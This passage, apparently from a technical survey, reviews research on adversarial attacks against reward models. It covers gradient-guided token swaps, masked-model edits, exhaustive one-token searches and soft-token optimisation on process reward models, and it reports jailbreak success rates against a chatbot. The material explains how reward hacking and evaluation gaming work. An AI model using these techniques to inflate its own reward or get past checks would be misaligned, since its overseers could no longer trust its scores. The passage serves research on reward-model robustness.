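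The attacks differed only in the source of their variants. The first took token swaps from the HotFlip estimate. The second made crude edits: inserting, deleting or swapping characters, and duplicating, deleting or swapping words. The third took replacements from a masked language model, ModernBERT-large. The averages in the third column count every failure as 512 steps. The last column, calculated from the other two, excludes failures.

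| Source of the edits | Success rate | Average steps | Average steps, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip estimate | 95.3% | 93.8 | about 73 |
| Crude character and word edits | 93.3% | 97.9 | about 68 |
| Masked language model | 99.3% | 48.6 | about 45 |

The gradient gave almost no advantage over crude edits. HotFlip succeeded on six more answers out of 300, but successful attacks took slightly fewer steps with the crude edits. HotFlip's average may be higher partly because it includes harder answers on which the crude edits failed. The masked language model needed about half as many steps as either method.

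This is possible because the search scores hundreds of proposals and keeps the best, so it can succeed even when most of them are poor. In another of the paper's tests, Tamber and colleagues inserted random, unrelated sentences into chosen answers without any search, and the score rose in only 2.33% of cases. If each of 256 independent edits had that same chance of raising the score, at least one would do so 99.8% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because edits to a rejected answer will have different odds and the variants in a beam are not independent.

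### Why the masked language model did better

The gradient was more useful against other kinds of model. Tamber and colleagues also attacked a retriever, which finds passages for a search query in a large collection, and a reranker, which sorts the passages that a retriever has found. There the attacker had to bring an irrelevant passage to the top of the results. They also attacked three stronger reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on 26 million preference pairs. The figures are average steps, with failures again counted as 512:

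| Model under attack | HotFlip | Crude edits | Masked language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, 0.1 billion parameters | 16.2 | 62.7 | 33.9 |
| Reranker, 0.6 billion | 61.8 | 122 | 87.6 |
| Tamber and colleagues' reward model, 3 billion | 93.8 | 97.9 | 48.6 |
| Skywork reward model, 1 billion | 230 | 198 | 111 |
| Skywork reward model, 3 billion | 308 | 347 | 180 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion | 166 | 215 | 118 |

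How well the linear estimate works seems to depend on what the models score rather than on their size. The estimate appears to get worse as models grow in the first three rows, in line with ARC's explanation, but not in the Skywork rows. HotFlip needed 2.1 times as many steps as the masked language model on the smallest Skywork model but only 1.4 times as many on the largest, and it beat the crude edits on the two larger ones.

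One of the paper's examples suggests why. The query asks whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage is about trees. HotFlip moved the passage to the top of the retriever's results in 40 swaps, adding fragments such as "starbucks" and "prescribed". A retriever rewards closeness to the query, so the gradient leads directly to words on the query's topic. A masked language model suggests words that suit a passage about trees, and it took 113 swaps to produce a text about coffee and lung compression. With a reward model, the gradient has no single topic to lead to, because both answers already address the prompt.

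Fluency may also matter. A reward model learns from comparisons between fluent answers, and a nonsensical token in the middle of one will usually lower the score. A swap chosen from the gradient has to raise the score enough to offset this drop, which is smaller for a word that fits its context. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but its examples are consistent with it. On the unsafe guide described earlier, the masked language model needed 195 swaps to outscore the refusal, HotFlip needed 371, and the crude method needed 4,295 edits, well beyond the 512 steps allowed in the main experiment. Tamber and colleagues found the masked language model's texts much more readable than the others.

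Part of the masked language model's advantage over HotFlip may come from the experiment's setup. As noted above, some of the model's swaps improve the answer, and the experiment had no judge to remove them. The model can also replace a whole word in one step, while HotFlip replaces one token. Adding a quality judge and counting the characters changed would show how much of the gap remains.

An attacker needs only a reward model's scores to use the crude edits or the masked language model, so hiding the weights would not have protected the reward model from either. Tamber and colleagues conclude that concentrating on HotFlip and GCG, as earlier research did, can be misguided. But they tested only edits to existing answers, with 16 variants from each text in the beam. The experiment doesn't show that gradients are equally unnecessary when a search starts from filler tokens, which give a masked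 language model no context to fit.

### How the budget changes the result

In the comparison of search budgets mentioned above, Tamber and colleagues used crude edits against two versions of their retriever, one undefended and one trained to resist such edits. The smaller search kept 8 texts, made 8 variants of each and stopped after 128 steps. The larger search, described above, can score 16 times as many variants.

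| Retriever | Success, smaller search | Success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained against crude edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The defence appears to stop most attacks with the smaller search, reducing the success rate to about an eighth, but nearly four attacks in five succeed with the larger search. Texts that fool the retriever still exist under the defence, but finding them takes more searching.

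Tamber and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on reward models, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Its direction is hardly in doubt, because an attack that succeeds within 128 steps also succeeds within 512. The effect would probably be large for the Skywork models, because HotFlip needed an average of 308 steps on the 3-billion-parameter version even with the full beam. Many of those attacks would have failed under a 128-step limit.

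Differences in search budget may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Bukharin and colleagues had little success with the synonym attack TextFooler, even though they made 50 attacks on each prompt and filtered them by the difference in reward. They attribute this to the method's small effect on meaning. Tamber and colleagues reached success rates of over 90%, but they used a different criterion of success and let the text drift for hundreds of steps with few restrictions.

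Attack strength also mattered in the original HotFlip experiments. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier to resist a fast version of their attack, which computes the gradient once and makes all the top-ranked character changes together. The full beam search, which recomputes the gradient after each change, still fooled this classifier on 69% of the texts.

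## Searching for the highest-scoring response from scratch

Tamber and colleagues started every attack from an existing answer. An attacker can also start from nothing and search for the highest-scoring reply. For one-token replies, the search needs no gradients because the attacker can score every token in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues did this in 2025 for ten open reward models, then used GCG to search for longer replies.

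### Scoring every one-token reply

The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Five developers built them, basing six on versions of Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which a single token can sensibly answer.

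The table shows some of the highest and lowest scores from two of these models, which the same developer trained on the same preference data. The table leaves out slurs and repeats of a word with different spacing or capitals.

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" 4.56, "felicity" 4.47, "sonder" 4.22, "Wonder" 4.19, "HOPE" 4.16 | "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25, "LIFE" 3.20, "CONNECTION" 2.97, "imagination" 2.84 |
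| Among the lowest | "Hitler" −9.56, "murderers" −9.50, "ransomware" −9.38, "massacres" −9.31 | ".assertFalse" −11.43, "homosexuals" −11.31, "jihadists" −11.06, ".startswith" −11.00 |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring responses are mostly words for violence, along with slurs and profanities, while the Llama-based model's are mostly fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the Gemma-based model, and training for helpfulness on the Llama-based one.

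None of the ten models ranks gibberish first. Eight rank some form of "love" highest, and the other two choose "LIFE" and "freedom". The search covered every token, so no other one-token reply to this question scores higher on these models. The result closest to an adversarial example comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model by the developer of the two models in the table. It ranks an end-of-text control token, which amounts to an empty reply, second and a piece of code, ".Nullable", sixth, both above "Happiness" in tenth.

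### The shape of the distribution

An exhaustive search scores every candidate, so it can show how unusual the highest-scoring one is, whereas a gradient search returns only one high-scoring text. On the small Gemma-based model, the tokens shared by Llama and Gemma have a mean score of −5.28 and a standard deviation of 1.40. "LOVE" is about seven standard deviations above that mean, while the lowest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary is only about three below it. All ten models' scores are skewed in this direction, though some only slightly. The skew isn't surprising, since only a few tokens are good replies. It may even be helpful, because reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards the top of the range.

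Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with a list that rates the emotional value of words from −5 to 5. Scores rose with the rating, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. For a question about the worst thing ever, the average slope across the models was steeper among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this pattern individually.

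The paper compares this to how people focus more on the merits of options when choosing one and more on their faults when rejecting one. It suggests that asking annotators which response is better, rather than which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. The experiment doesn't test this. A simpler explanation is that someone who asks for the greatest thing ever has a reason to distinguish "love" from "nice", while "murder" and "war" are about equally wrong.

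"Depends" and "impossible" score well on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and many code fragments score badly on both, so one ranking isn't the reverse of the other. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect these rankings.

### Frequent words and names of groups

A common word might score higher than a rare one just because it is common. To test this, Christian and colleagues regressed the scores on the logarithm of each word's frequency in English. Positive words are also more common in general, so they repeated the analysis with emotional value held constant. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, with a statistically significant positive effect of frequency:

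| Question | Frequency alone | Emotional value held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The paper presents this as a version of the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often encountered, and suggests that it may come from the language models the reward models are built on. The result for "worst" supports a real frequency effect, but most of the apparent effect for "best" disappears with the adjustment, so the bias is less general than the first column indicates.

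The low scores for some groups of people are more worrying. On the small Gemma-based model, the tokens with the lowest combined scores for "best" and "worst" include "Jews", "Africans", "Asians" and "Hispanics", but also "whites" and "Germans". A low score is right for the "worst" question, where naming a people would be hateful, but it is harder to defend for the "best" question. Christian and colleagues think the names of groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses, so the model learns to penalise the name itself. Hate speech classifiers have shown the same fault, but the explanation is hard to check here because developers document their preference data poorly.

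The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as replies to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. "Human sexual activity" came 45th and about 5,900th, respectively. Some disagreement is expected because the site's users are not a representative sample, see pictures and can ask for more context, but these factors don't easily explain differences of thousands of places.

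The models also disagreed with each other. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, averaged 0.55 between pairs of models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models ordered about 78% of item pairs the same way, and a model and the website's users about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The model that ranked the end-of-text token second ranked "Sports bra" first.

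### Values that come from the base model

Reward models trained for the same purpose can rank words very differently. To help explain why, a regression in the 2025 paper related the similarity of two models' rankings to their base model, developer, size and place on RewardBench. The best-fitting version kept leaderboard place (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05). But three of the four Gemma-based models were the three highest-placed of the ten, so a regression on this sample can't separate the two factors well.

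Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the base model's role. They used psychology word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The same ten reward models scored these words as replies to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher; the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

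The difference is one of degree, since communion words outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both model families. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. Four of the six Llama-based models also ranked "love" first in the 2025 rankings.

The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, assign to these words as replies. The pattern was present after pretraining, before any instruction tuning or reward-model training.

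They then turned the difference between two language models into a reward of its own. Under the KL-penalised objective from the first section, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(policy(y | x) / starting model(y | x)) + C(x)

Any two language models can take the two roles, so one can ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log ratio gives too much weight to tokens that both models almost never write. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log ratio of only 1.6. Christian and colleagues multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which makes the first token's value negligible and the second's 0.48.

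They used this measure to rank all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. For the step from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 3-billion-parameter Llama, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead of only the pair of asterisks that marks bold type. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they tested.

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and searched the whole vocabulary again after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models in agency and communion was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but did not close. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced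 the gap, and the two models came close together at roughly 100,000 pairs. A third base model, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with Llama did not close even with the largest dataset.

The gap between the Gemma and Llama models in the first table was still large after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Both models come from a series whose training method also preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think the method may preserve the base model's biases too, but haven't tested this. If it does, the contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" is sharper than it would be for most reward models.

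The Qwen-based model also produced a clear one-token adversarial example. Early in preference training, its five highest-scoring tokens included "Learning" and "Understanding". By the end, the highest-scoring token was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", which appears in the warranty disclaimers of software licences.

### Why exhaustive search stops at one token

A computer that can score 1,000 short replies a second would take about two minutes to score Llama's 128,000 one-token replies. The 16 billion two-token replies would take about six months, and the three-token replies more than 60,000 years.

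An auditor can still prove that a longer reply is a local optimum, meaning that no single-token swap would raise its score. For a three-token reply and a Gemma-based reward model, this requires scoring about 768,000 alternatives, three times as many as in the one-token search. A reply that differs in two or three places could still score higher.

One-token replies are also unlike anything a reward model normally scores. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their findings carry over to training, where a policy writes whole answers and the KL penalty restrains it. A bias towards the word "freedom" may have little effect on the score of a 300-word answer about tax law.

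### Longer replies with GCG

For longer replies, Christian and colleagues adapted nanoGCG, an open implementation of GCG. They replaced its usual objective with a squared error on the reward. With a target score t, the loss is

loss = (r(x, y) − t)²

If t is higher than any score the search can reach, lowering the loss is the same as raising the reward. Setting t below every reachable score makes the search look for the lowest-scoring reply instead. GCG only swaps tokens, so the length of the reply stays fixed.

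With replies of two to five tokens, the original algorithm tended to keep returning to the same replies, as the toy search did with "zx the" and "sorry the". The researchers therefore added modifications from Faster-GCG, a later version of the algorithm, which they found especially important at these lengths.

The short searches used the small Gemma-based model and started from two or three copies of the letter x. These are some of the results for the questions that ask for one word:

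| Question | Goal | Reply found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Highest | "** LIFE." | +9.45 |
| Greatest thing ever | Highest | "** LOVE **" | +9.05 |
| Greatest thing ever | Lowest | A code fragment followed by "Jews" | −11.16 |
| Worst thing ever | Highest | "** regret" | +4.56 |
| Worst thing ever | Lowest | A code fragment followed by "Jews" | −11.92 |

"LOVE" scored 4.56, proven to be the highest score of any one-token reply to the first question. Adding asterisks on either side raised the score by about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this increase corresponds to odds of nearly 90 to 1 that the version with asterisks is the better answer, although both versions have the same content.

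To search for longer replies, the researchers stopped asking for one word. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, a search starting from about twenty x's ended at "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored +9.68. For the worst thing ever, a similar start led to "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS!", which scored +7.52. Searches for the lowest score ended in strings of code at around −16 to −17. One started from a list of words the model scored highly, such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "bliss", and still ended in code at −16.25.

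Many of the highest-scoring replies are ungrammatical, and several contain emoji. Replies that call the question a matter of opinion scored well for both "best" and "worst". This is partly due to the starting text, because some searches began with a sentence saying that there is no objectively best or worst thing. The "PHD HERE" reply is better evidence that the reward model favors such replies, since that search began with only x's and still produced "Never measurable, debated".

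The paper also notes that the highest scores for "worst" are generally lower than those for "best" or "greatest". This difference is hard to interpret because the questions may have different zero points. For the same reason, the long reply's score of +9.68 can't be compared with the +9.45 for "** LIFE.", which answers a different question.

The long replies also aren't compared with a good answer, so we can't tell whether they outscore one. "** LOVE **" can be compared with "LOVE", but it isn't a worse reply. For the long replies, a natural comparison would be the sentences the searches started from. One search started from "There is no objectively best thing ever. It's subjective. Everyone has their own preferences." It ended at a garbled version of the same idea, which included the phrase "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss" and scored +9.34. The search probably raised the score,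 but the paper gives no score for the original sentence, so the size of the gain is unknown.

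## Optimising soft tokens and making them discrete

HotFlip and GCG work on real text at every step and use the gradient only to shortlist swaps. Other attacks optimise soft tokens, which are adjustable vectors, and convert them to real tokens only at the end of the search. The attacker puts a soft token at each position they can change and raises the reward by gradient ascent, repeatedly computing the gradient and moving all the vectors a little way along it. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, while a round of GCG takes hundreds of forward passes. However, it is hard to turn the finished vectors into tokens that still score highly.

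### Free vectors and mixtures

The simplest soft token is a vector that can take any value. In the toy reward model from the section on token swaps, the reward is s₁ + s₂ − 0.5 · s₁², where s₁ and s₂ are the entries of the summed embeddings, so a search over such vectors can raise the reward without limit by increasing s₂. Two copies of the vector (0.5, 50) score 100.5, but replacing each with the nearest token, "thus" at (1, 1), gives "thus thus", which scores only 2.0.

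A mixture of tokens keeps the search closer to the vocabulary. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gave each position i one adjustable number θ for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network receives the weighted average of the token embeddings:

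p_{i,v} = exp(θ_{i,v}) / Σ_u exp(θ_{i,u})

e(p_i) = Σ_v p_{i,v} · e_v

If one token has all the weight, the average is that token's embedding. With Llama 3's vocabulary, 100 positions give 12.8 million numbers to adjust. Guo and colleagues attacked text classifiers and added terms to the objective to keep the texts fluent and close to the original meaning. They reduced one classifier's accuracy on news stories to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for a leading attack that didn't use gradients.

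A mixture can score well even when none of its tokens does. In the toy model, an equal mixture of "zx" (3, 0) and "sorry" (−1, 0) has the embedding (1, 0). Followed by "the" (0, 0), it scores 0.5. But "zx the" and "sorry the" both score −1.5, so rounding the mixture to either token lowers the score by 2 points.

### The Gumbel-softmax step

Guo and colleagues wanted real texts, drawn at random according to the weights, to fool the classifier. A random draw has no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights either leaves the drawn token as it was or replaces it entirely. They therefore used a smooth substitute called Gumbel-softmax:

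w_{i,v} = exp((θ_{i,v} + g_{i,v}) / T) / Σ_u exp((θ_{i,u} + g_{i,u}) / T)

Each g is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the highest θ + g would sample each token with exactly its probability p. The formula replaces this choice of a single token with a mixture w. Nearly all the weight goes to one token when the temperature T is low, and it spreads over the vocabulary as T rises. The network takes w as input, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the formula to θ.

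Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, use a related technique, the straight-through estimator, to improve a language model's answers. In the forward pass, the reward model reads only the token with the highest θ at each position. The backward pass computes the gradient as if the reward model had read the softmax mixture. The reward therefore always belongs to real tokens, although the gradient is only approximate. The quantity to maximise is

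λ · r(x, y) + log P(y | x)

where P is the language model's probability of writing the answer. Wang and colleagues include the second term to limit reward hacking, much as the KL penalty does in training. They also keep only the first token of each optimised answer, let the language model write the rest again, and accept the change only if the reward rises. An attacker looking for gibberish can run the same optimisation without the second term.

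### Forcing each mixture towards one token

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) points out that Gumbel-softmax by itself doesn't push the probabilities p towards a single token. At a low temperature, each sample resembles a real text, but different samples may contain different tokens.

An entropy penalty supplies the missing pressure. Tiwari and colleagues use one in their attack on process reward models. They maximise the average reward over a batch of wrong solutions minus λ · Ω, where

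Ω = −Σ_i Σ_v p_{i,v} · log p_{i,v}

A position contributes 0 to Ω if one token has all the weight, 0.69 if two tokens share the weight equally, and 11.8 if the weight is spread evenly over 128,000 tokens. The attacker starts with a small λ, so that the search can explore mixtures of tokens, and then increases it to push each position towards a single token.

The penalty works only if it exceeds the reward gained by mixing tokens. In the toy example, the mixture of "zx" and "sorry" scores 2 points more than either token, so λ has to exceed about 2.9 for a single token to be preferable. Tiwari and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on rewards between 0 and 1. With 100 added tokens, an even split between two tokens at every position would incur a penalty of 6.9 at the final λ, which far exceeds any possible gain in reward. With one added token, the penalty would be only 0.069, so a mixture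 could survive.

Geisler and colleagues restrict the weights directly. After every gradient step, they move the weights at each position to the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, which makes many of them exactly zero. A further adjustment limits how evenly the remaining weight can spread. In one example, this left about 10 possible tokens per position out of about 65,000.

### The loss from rounding

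A soft token that works can become useless when the attacker replaces it with a real token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single vector that made a language model keep reasoning without ever finishing its answer. Placed in front of 50 mathematics questions, it made the model run to the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. When the researchers replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before training. That token was often further away than the vector could move without the attack failing. Adding noise and repeatedly rounding the vector during training did not fully solve the problem.

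Guo and colleagues also warned that some texts drawn from the optimised weights may fail even when the search has minimised its loss. They drew several texts and tested each on the real classifier. At every step of their search, Geisler and colleagues take the highest-weighted token at each position, score the resulting text exactly and record the best text so far. If the search goes too long without finding a better text, it restarts from the best one.

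With these precautions, soft tokens can compete with GCG. Given 60 seconds per request (an average from attacking 25 prompts in parallel), Geisler and colleagues' method made a chatbot with 7 billion parameters comply with 87% of harmful requests, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for the method of Guo and colleagues. Geisler and colleagues' search still sometimes needed many steps to find a better real text, and they conclude that effective real prompts are much harder to find than effective mixtures.

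### Attacking process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to three process reward models for mathematics: Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first appended one free vector to each wrong solution in a batch and optimised it to raise the smaller Skywork model's scores. This alone raised the average reward substantially.

They then searched for 1, 50 or 100 real tokens using Gumbel-softmax and the entropy penalty. Each search optimised the average score of eight wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems for 1,000 iterations. To test whether the tokens would work on other solutions, the researchers added them to eight wrong solutions from AIME 2025. The settings list one random seed. In the table, the 2024 figures are the best reward during the search and the 2025 figures are averages on the held-out solutions:

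| Reward model and solutions | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 2024 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 1.5B, 2025 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B, 2024 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork 7B, 2025 | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B, 2024 | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 7B, 2025 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

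The result for the small Skywork model is strong despite the small sample. One sequence of 100 tokens tripled the average score of solutions not used in the search. The sequences consisted mostly of formatting tokens and mathematical connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Arbitrary tokens do not have this effect. At the start of the 100-token search, before the optimiser had improved the mixtures, the average reward was 0.11, less than half its value with no added tokens.

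The position of the tokens also helps the attack. For Skywork, Tiwari and colleagues use the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution, and they append the tokens at the end, right next to where the network computes that score.

The larger Skywork model's score rose by at most 0.07 on either set. Tiwari and colleagues call this partial robustness and suggest that larger models have more distributed representations, which are harder to exploit by adding tokens. However, they compare only two sizes, and the one-token search on the larger model finished below the score with no added tokens, which suggests that the search itself had trouble.

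### Are the scores for real text?

Tiwari and colleagues describe the sequences as discrete and cite the falling entropy as evidence. On the small Skywork model, the reward rose from 0.11 to 0.95 as the entropy fell. But they don't report replacing each mixture with its highest-weighted token and scoring the resulting text. The 2024 column contains the best reward during training, which could have come from a mixture.

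Tiwari and colleagues set the temperature T to 1, at which Gumbel-softmax samples can mix tokens noticeably even when the entropy is close to zero. Suppose that one token at a position has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. One sample in twelve then gives the first token less than 90% of the weight. In a sequence of 100 such positions, about eight would be mixed to this degree in any one sample.

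The main result probably holds after rounding. The penalty on 100 tokens was strong by the end, typical tokens were identifiable, and the sequence also worked on the held-out solutions. The one-token figures are less certain because the penalty on a single mixture was so weak. Rescoring the rounded sequences, ideally after converting them to text and tokenising them again, would show whether the results hold and would take almost no compute.

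### The width of the high-reward region

A sequence is easier to exploit if similar sequences also score highly. Tiwari and colleagues therefore shifted the added tokens in various directions, plotted the average reward as a surface and measured the volume beneath it. They read a larger volume as a broader high-reward region:

| Reward model | 1 random token | 100 random tokens | 100 optimised tokens |
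|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 1.02 | 0.69 | 1.49 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.42 | 0.42 | 1.57 |

On the small Skywork model, the volume around the optimised sequence is 2.2 times that around random tokens. But volume depends on both height and width. If both surfaces cover the same area, the ratio shows only that the average reward is 2.2 times as high near the optimised sequence, and a high peak with steep sides could also produce that. Comparing how far the reward falls at a fixed distance from each centre would measure width more directly.

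A wide region of soft tokens may also contain no real ones, as the deadlock attack showed. Testing whether a policy could find a high-scoring sequence by chance would require swapping some of the sequence's tokens for other real tokens and scoring the results.

### Does the Qwen model resist the attack?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model "resists optimization entirely". Its best reward with 100 added tokens was 0.437, well below the 0.658 it gave the same solutions without added tokens. Their explanation is that a solution's score is the minimum over its steps, so raising one step's score pushes others down.

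A search that ends with a lower score than the unedited text has not found the model's limits. The attacker could get 0.658 by leaving the solution alone. Even if the attacker must add one token, a space or a line break would probably change the score only slightly, yet the one-token search finished at 0.355. Trying every possible token, as Christian and colleagues did for one-token replies, could check this.

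The comparison with the unedited text may also understate the optimiser's progress. The volume around random tokens on the Qwen model falls from 1.42 with one token to 0.42 with 100, so a search that begins with 100 arbitrary tokens probably starts far below 0.658. The volume around the optimised sequence is 1.57, the largest in the study and nearly four times the 0.42 around random tokens. The optimiser apparently improved the added tokens a great deal, but not enough to make up for the drop caused by inserting them. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen weaknesses may be specific to each solution, since the gains didn't transfer, which is a weaker claim than complete resistance.

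The minimum also makes the gradient less useful. Suppose that the steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The gradient of the minimum depends only on the second step, so the optimiser has no information about what its changes will do to the other two. It may raise the second step to 0.5 and lower the third to 0.2, then start to repair the third and damage the second again. A smooth minimum takes every step into account:

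smooth minimum = −(1/α) · log Σ_i exp(−α · r_i)

With a large α, this is close to the true minimum, but steps with nearly equal scores all contribute to the gradient. An attacker could follow the gradient of the smooth version and still score each candidate with the true minimum. Tiwari and colleagues don't report trying this.

The Qwen attack also differs from the Skywork attack in where the tokens were placed. The Qwen model is meant to find the first wrong step, so tokens after that step would have no influence. The researchers therefore inserted them between the question and the solution, where they had to affect the scores of steps further along. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested how much such distance matters in a different task, using a search called ARCA to find tokens that would make the language model LLaMA produce toxic text. The search succeeded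 61% of the time when the tokens came after the question and 2% of the time when they came before it. Token position, as well as the models themselves, may partly explain the contrast between Skywork and Qwen.

Eight solutions are too few to settle the question. Without added tokens, the Qwen model averaged 0.658 on the 2024 solutions and 0.287 on the 2025 ones, a difference of 0.371 between two small sets with no attack. The fall from 0.658 to 0.437 is smaller, and two solutions dropping from 1 to 0 would more than account for it. An average of 0.658 is also a poor result for a model that should find an error in each of these solutions.

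### When unhelpful gradients pass for robustness

The same problem has occurred with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference, all of which appeared to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients being missing, random or otherwise useless for finding adversarial images, which still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

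One of these attacks handles any part of a network that has no useful gradient. The forward pass uses the part unchanged, and the backward pass replaces it with a similar function that does have one. The straight-through estimator is a special case, and for the Qwen model the replacement could be a smooth minimum. Nobody designed the Qwen model's scoring rule to block attacks, but Athalye and colleagues found that a network's design can also spoil gradients unintentionally.

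They list several warning signs, and two of them have counterparts here. One is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. In the reinforcement learning runs of Tiwari and colleagues, a policy trained only on the Qwen model's scores reached a reward of 1.0, while the gradient search never exceeded 0.437, though the policy had more freedom because it could write the whole response. The other sign is that increasing the budget doesn't improve success. On the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens did no better than 50.

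Simple edits made without gradients have also raised the Qwen model's scores. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, inserted redundant steps that restated or checked earlier work and left the final answer unchanged. The score rose by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions. This is only supporting evidence, because many of those solutions were correct and the scoring rule may have differed. Shihab and colleagues analyse the edit for scores averaged over steps, where adding five restatements scored at 0.9 to five steps averaging 0.5 would raise the average to 0.7. If the solution's score is instead its lowest step score, an added step can raise it only by changing the scores of other steps.

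The warning signs don't settle the question either way. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to researchers treating the list as a conclusive test, because it misses some cases of useless gradients. A defence that shows none of the signs may still seem strong because its gradients are useless.

A more direct check, like the input-recovery test of Skapars and colleagues, is to run the attack on a problem known to have a solution. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* did this with GPT-2. The researchers tried huge numbers of short token sequences in front of fixed passages and recorded next tokens that the model produced only about once in a million tries. They then tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced the rare token. Brute force had already found one, so every failure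 was due to the attack. The method of Guo and colleagues solved 3.1% of the cases, and ARCA solved 11.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, they solved 9.5% and 30.6%.

Those tasks were harder than the ones the attacks were built for, and the success on the small Skywork model shows that Gumbel-softmax can find high-scoring sequences for some reward models. But the same kind of test would be useful for the Qwen model. An auditor could score every one-token insertion, pick the solutions that some token improves, and measure how often the gradient search finds an improvement on them. If it usually failed, its failure with 100 tokens would be little evidence that the model is robust. If it usually succeeded, the case for robustness would be stronger, though no number of failed attacks can prove it.

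## Search without gradients

Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search stalled on the Qwen process reward model, but a policy trained only on that model's scores reached a reward of 1.0. An attacker can deliberately use the same method to train a language model (the attack model) to write texts that a reward model overrates. The attacker only needs to be able to submit texts and read their scores.

### Learning from scores

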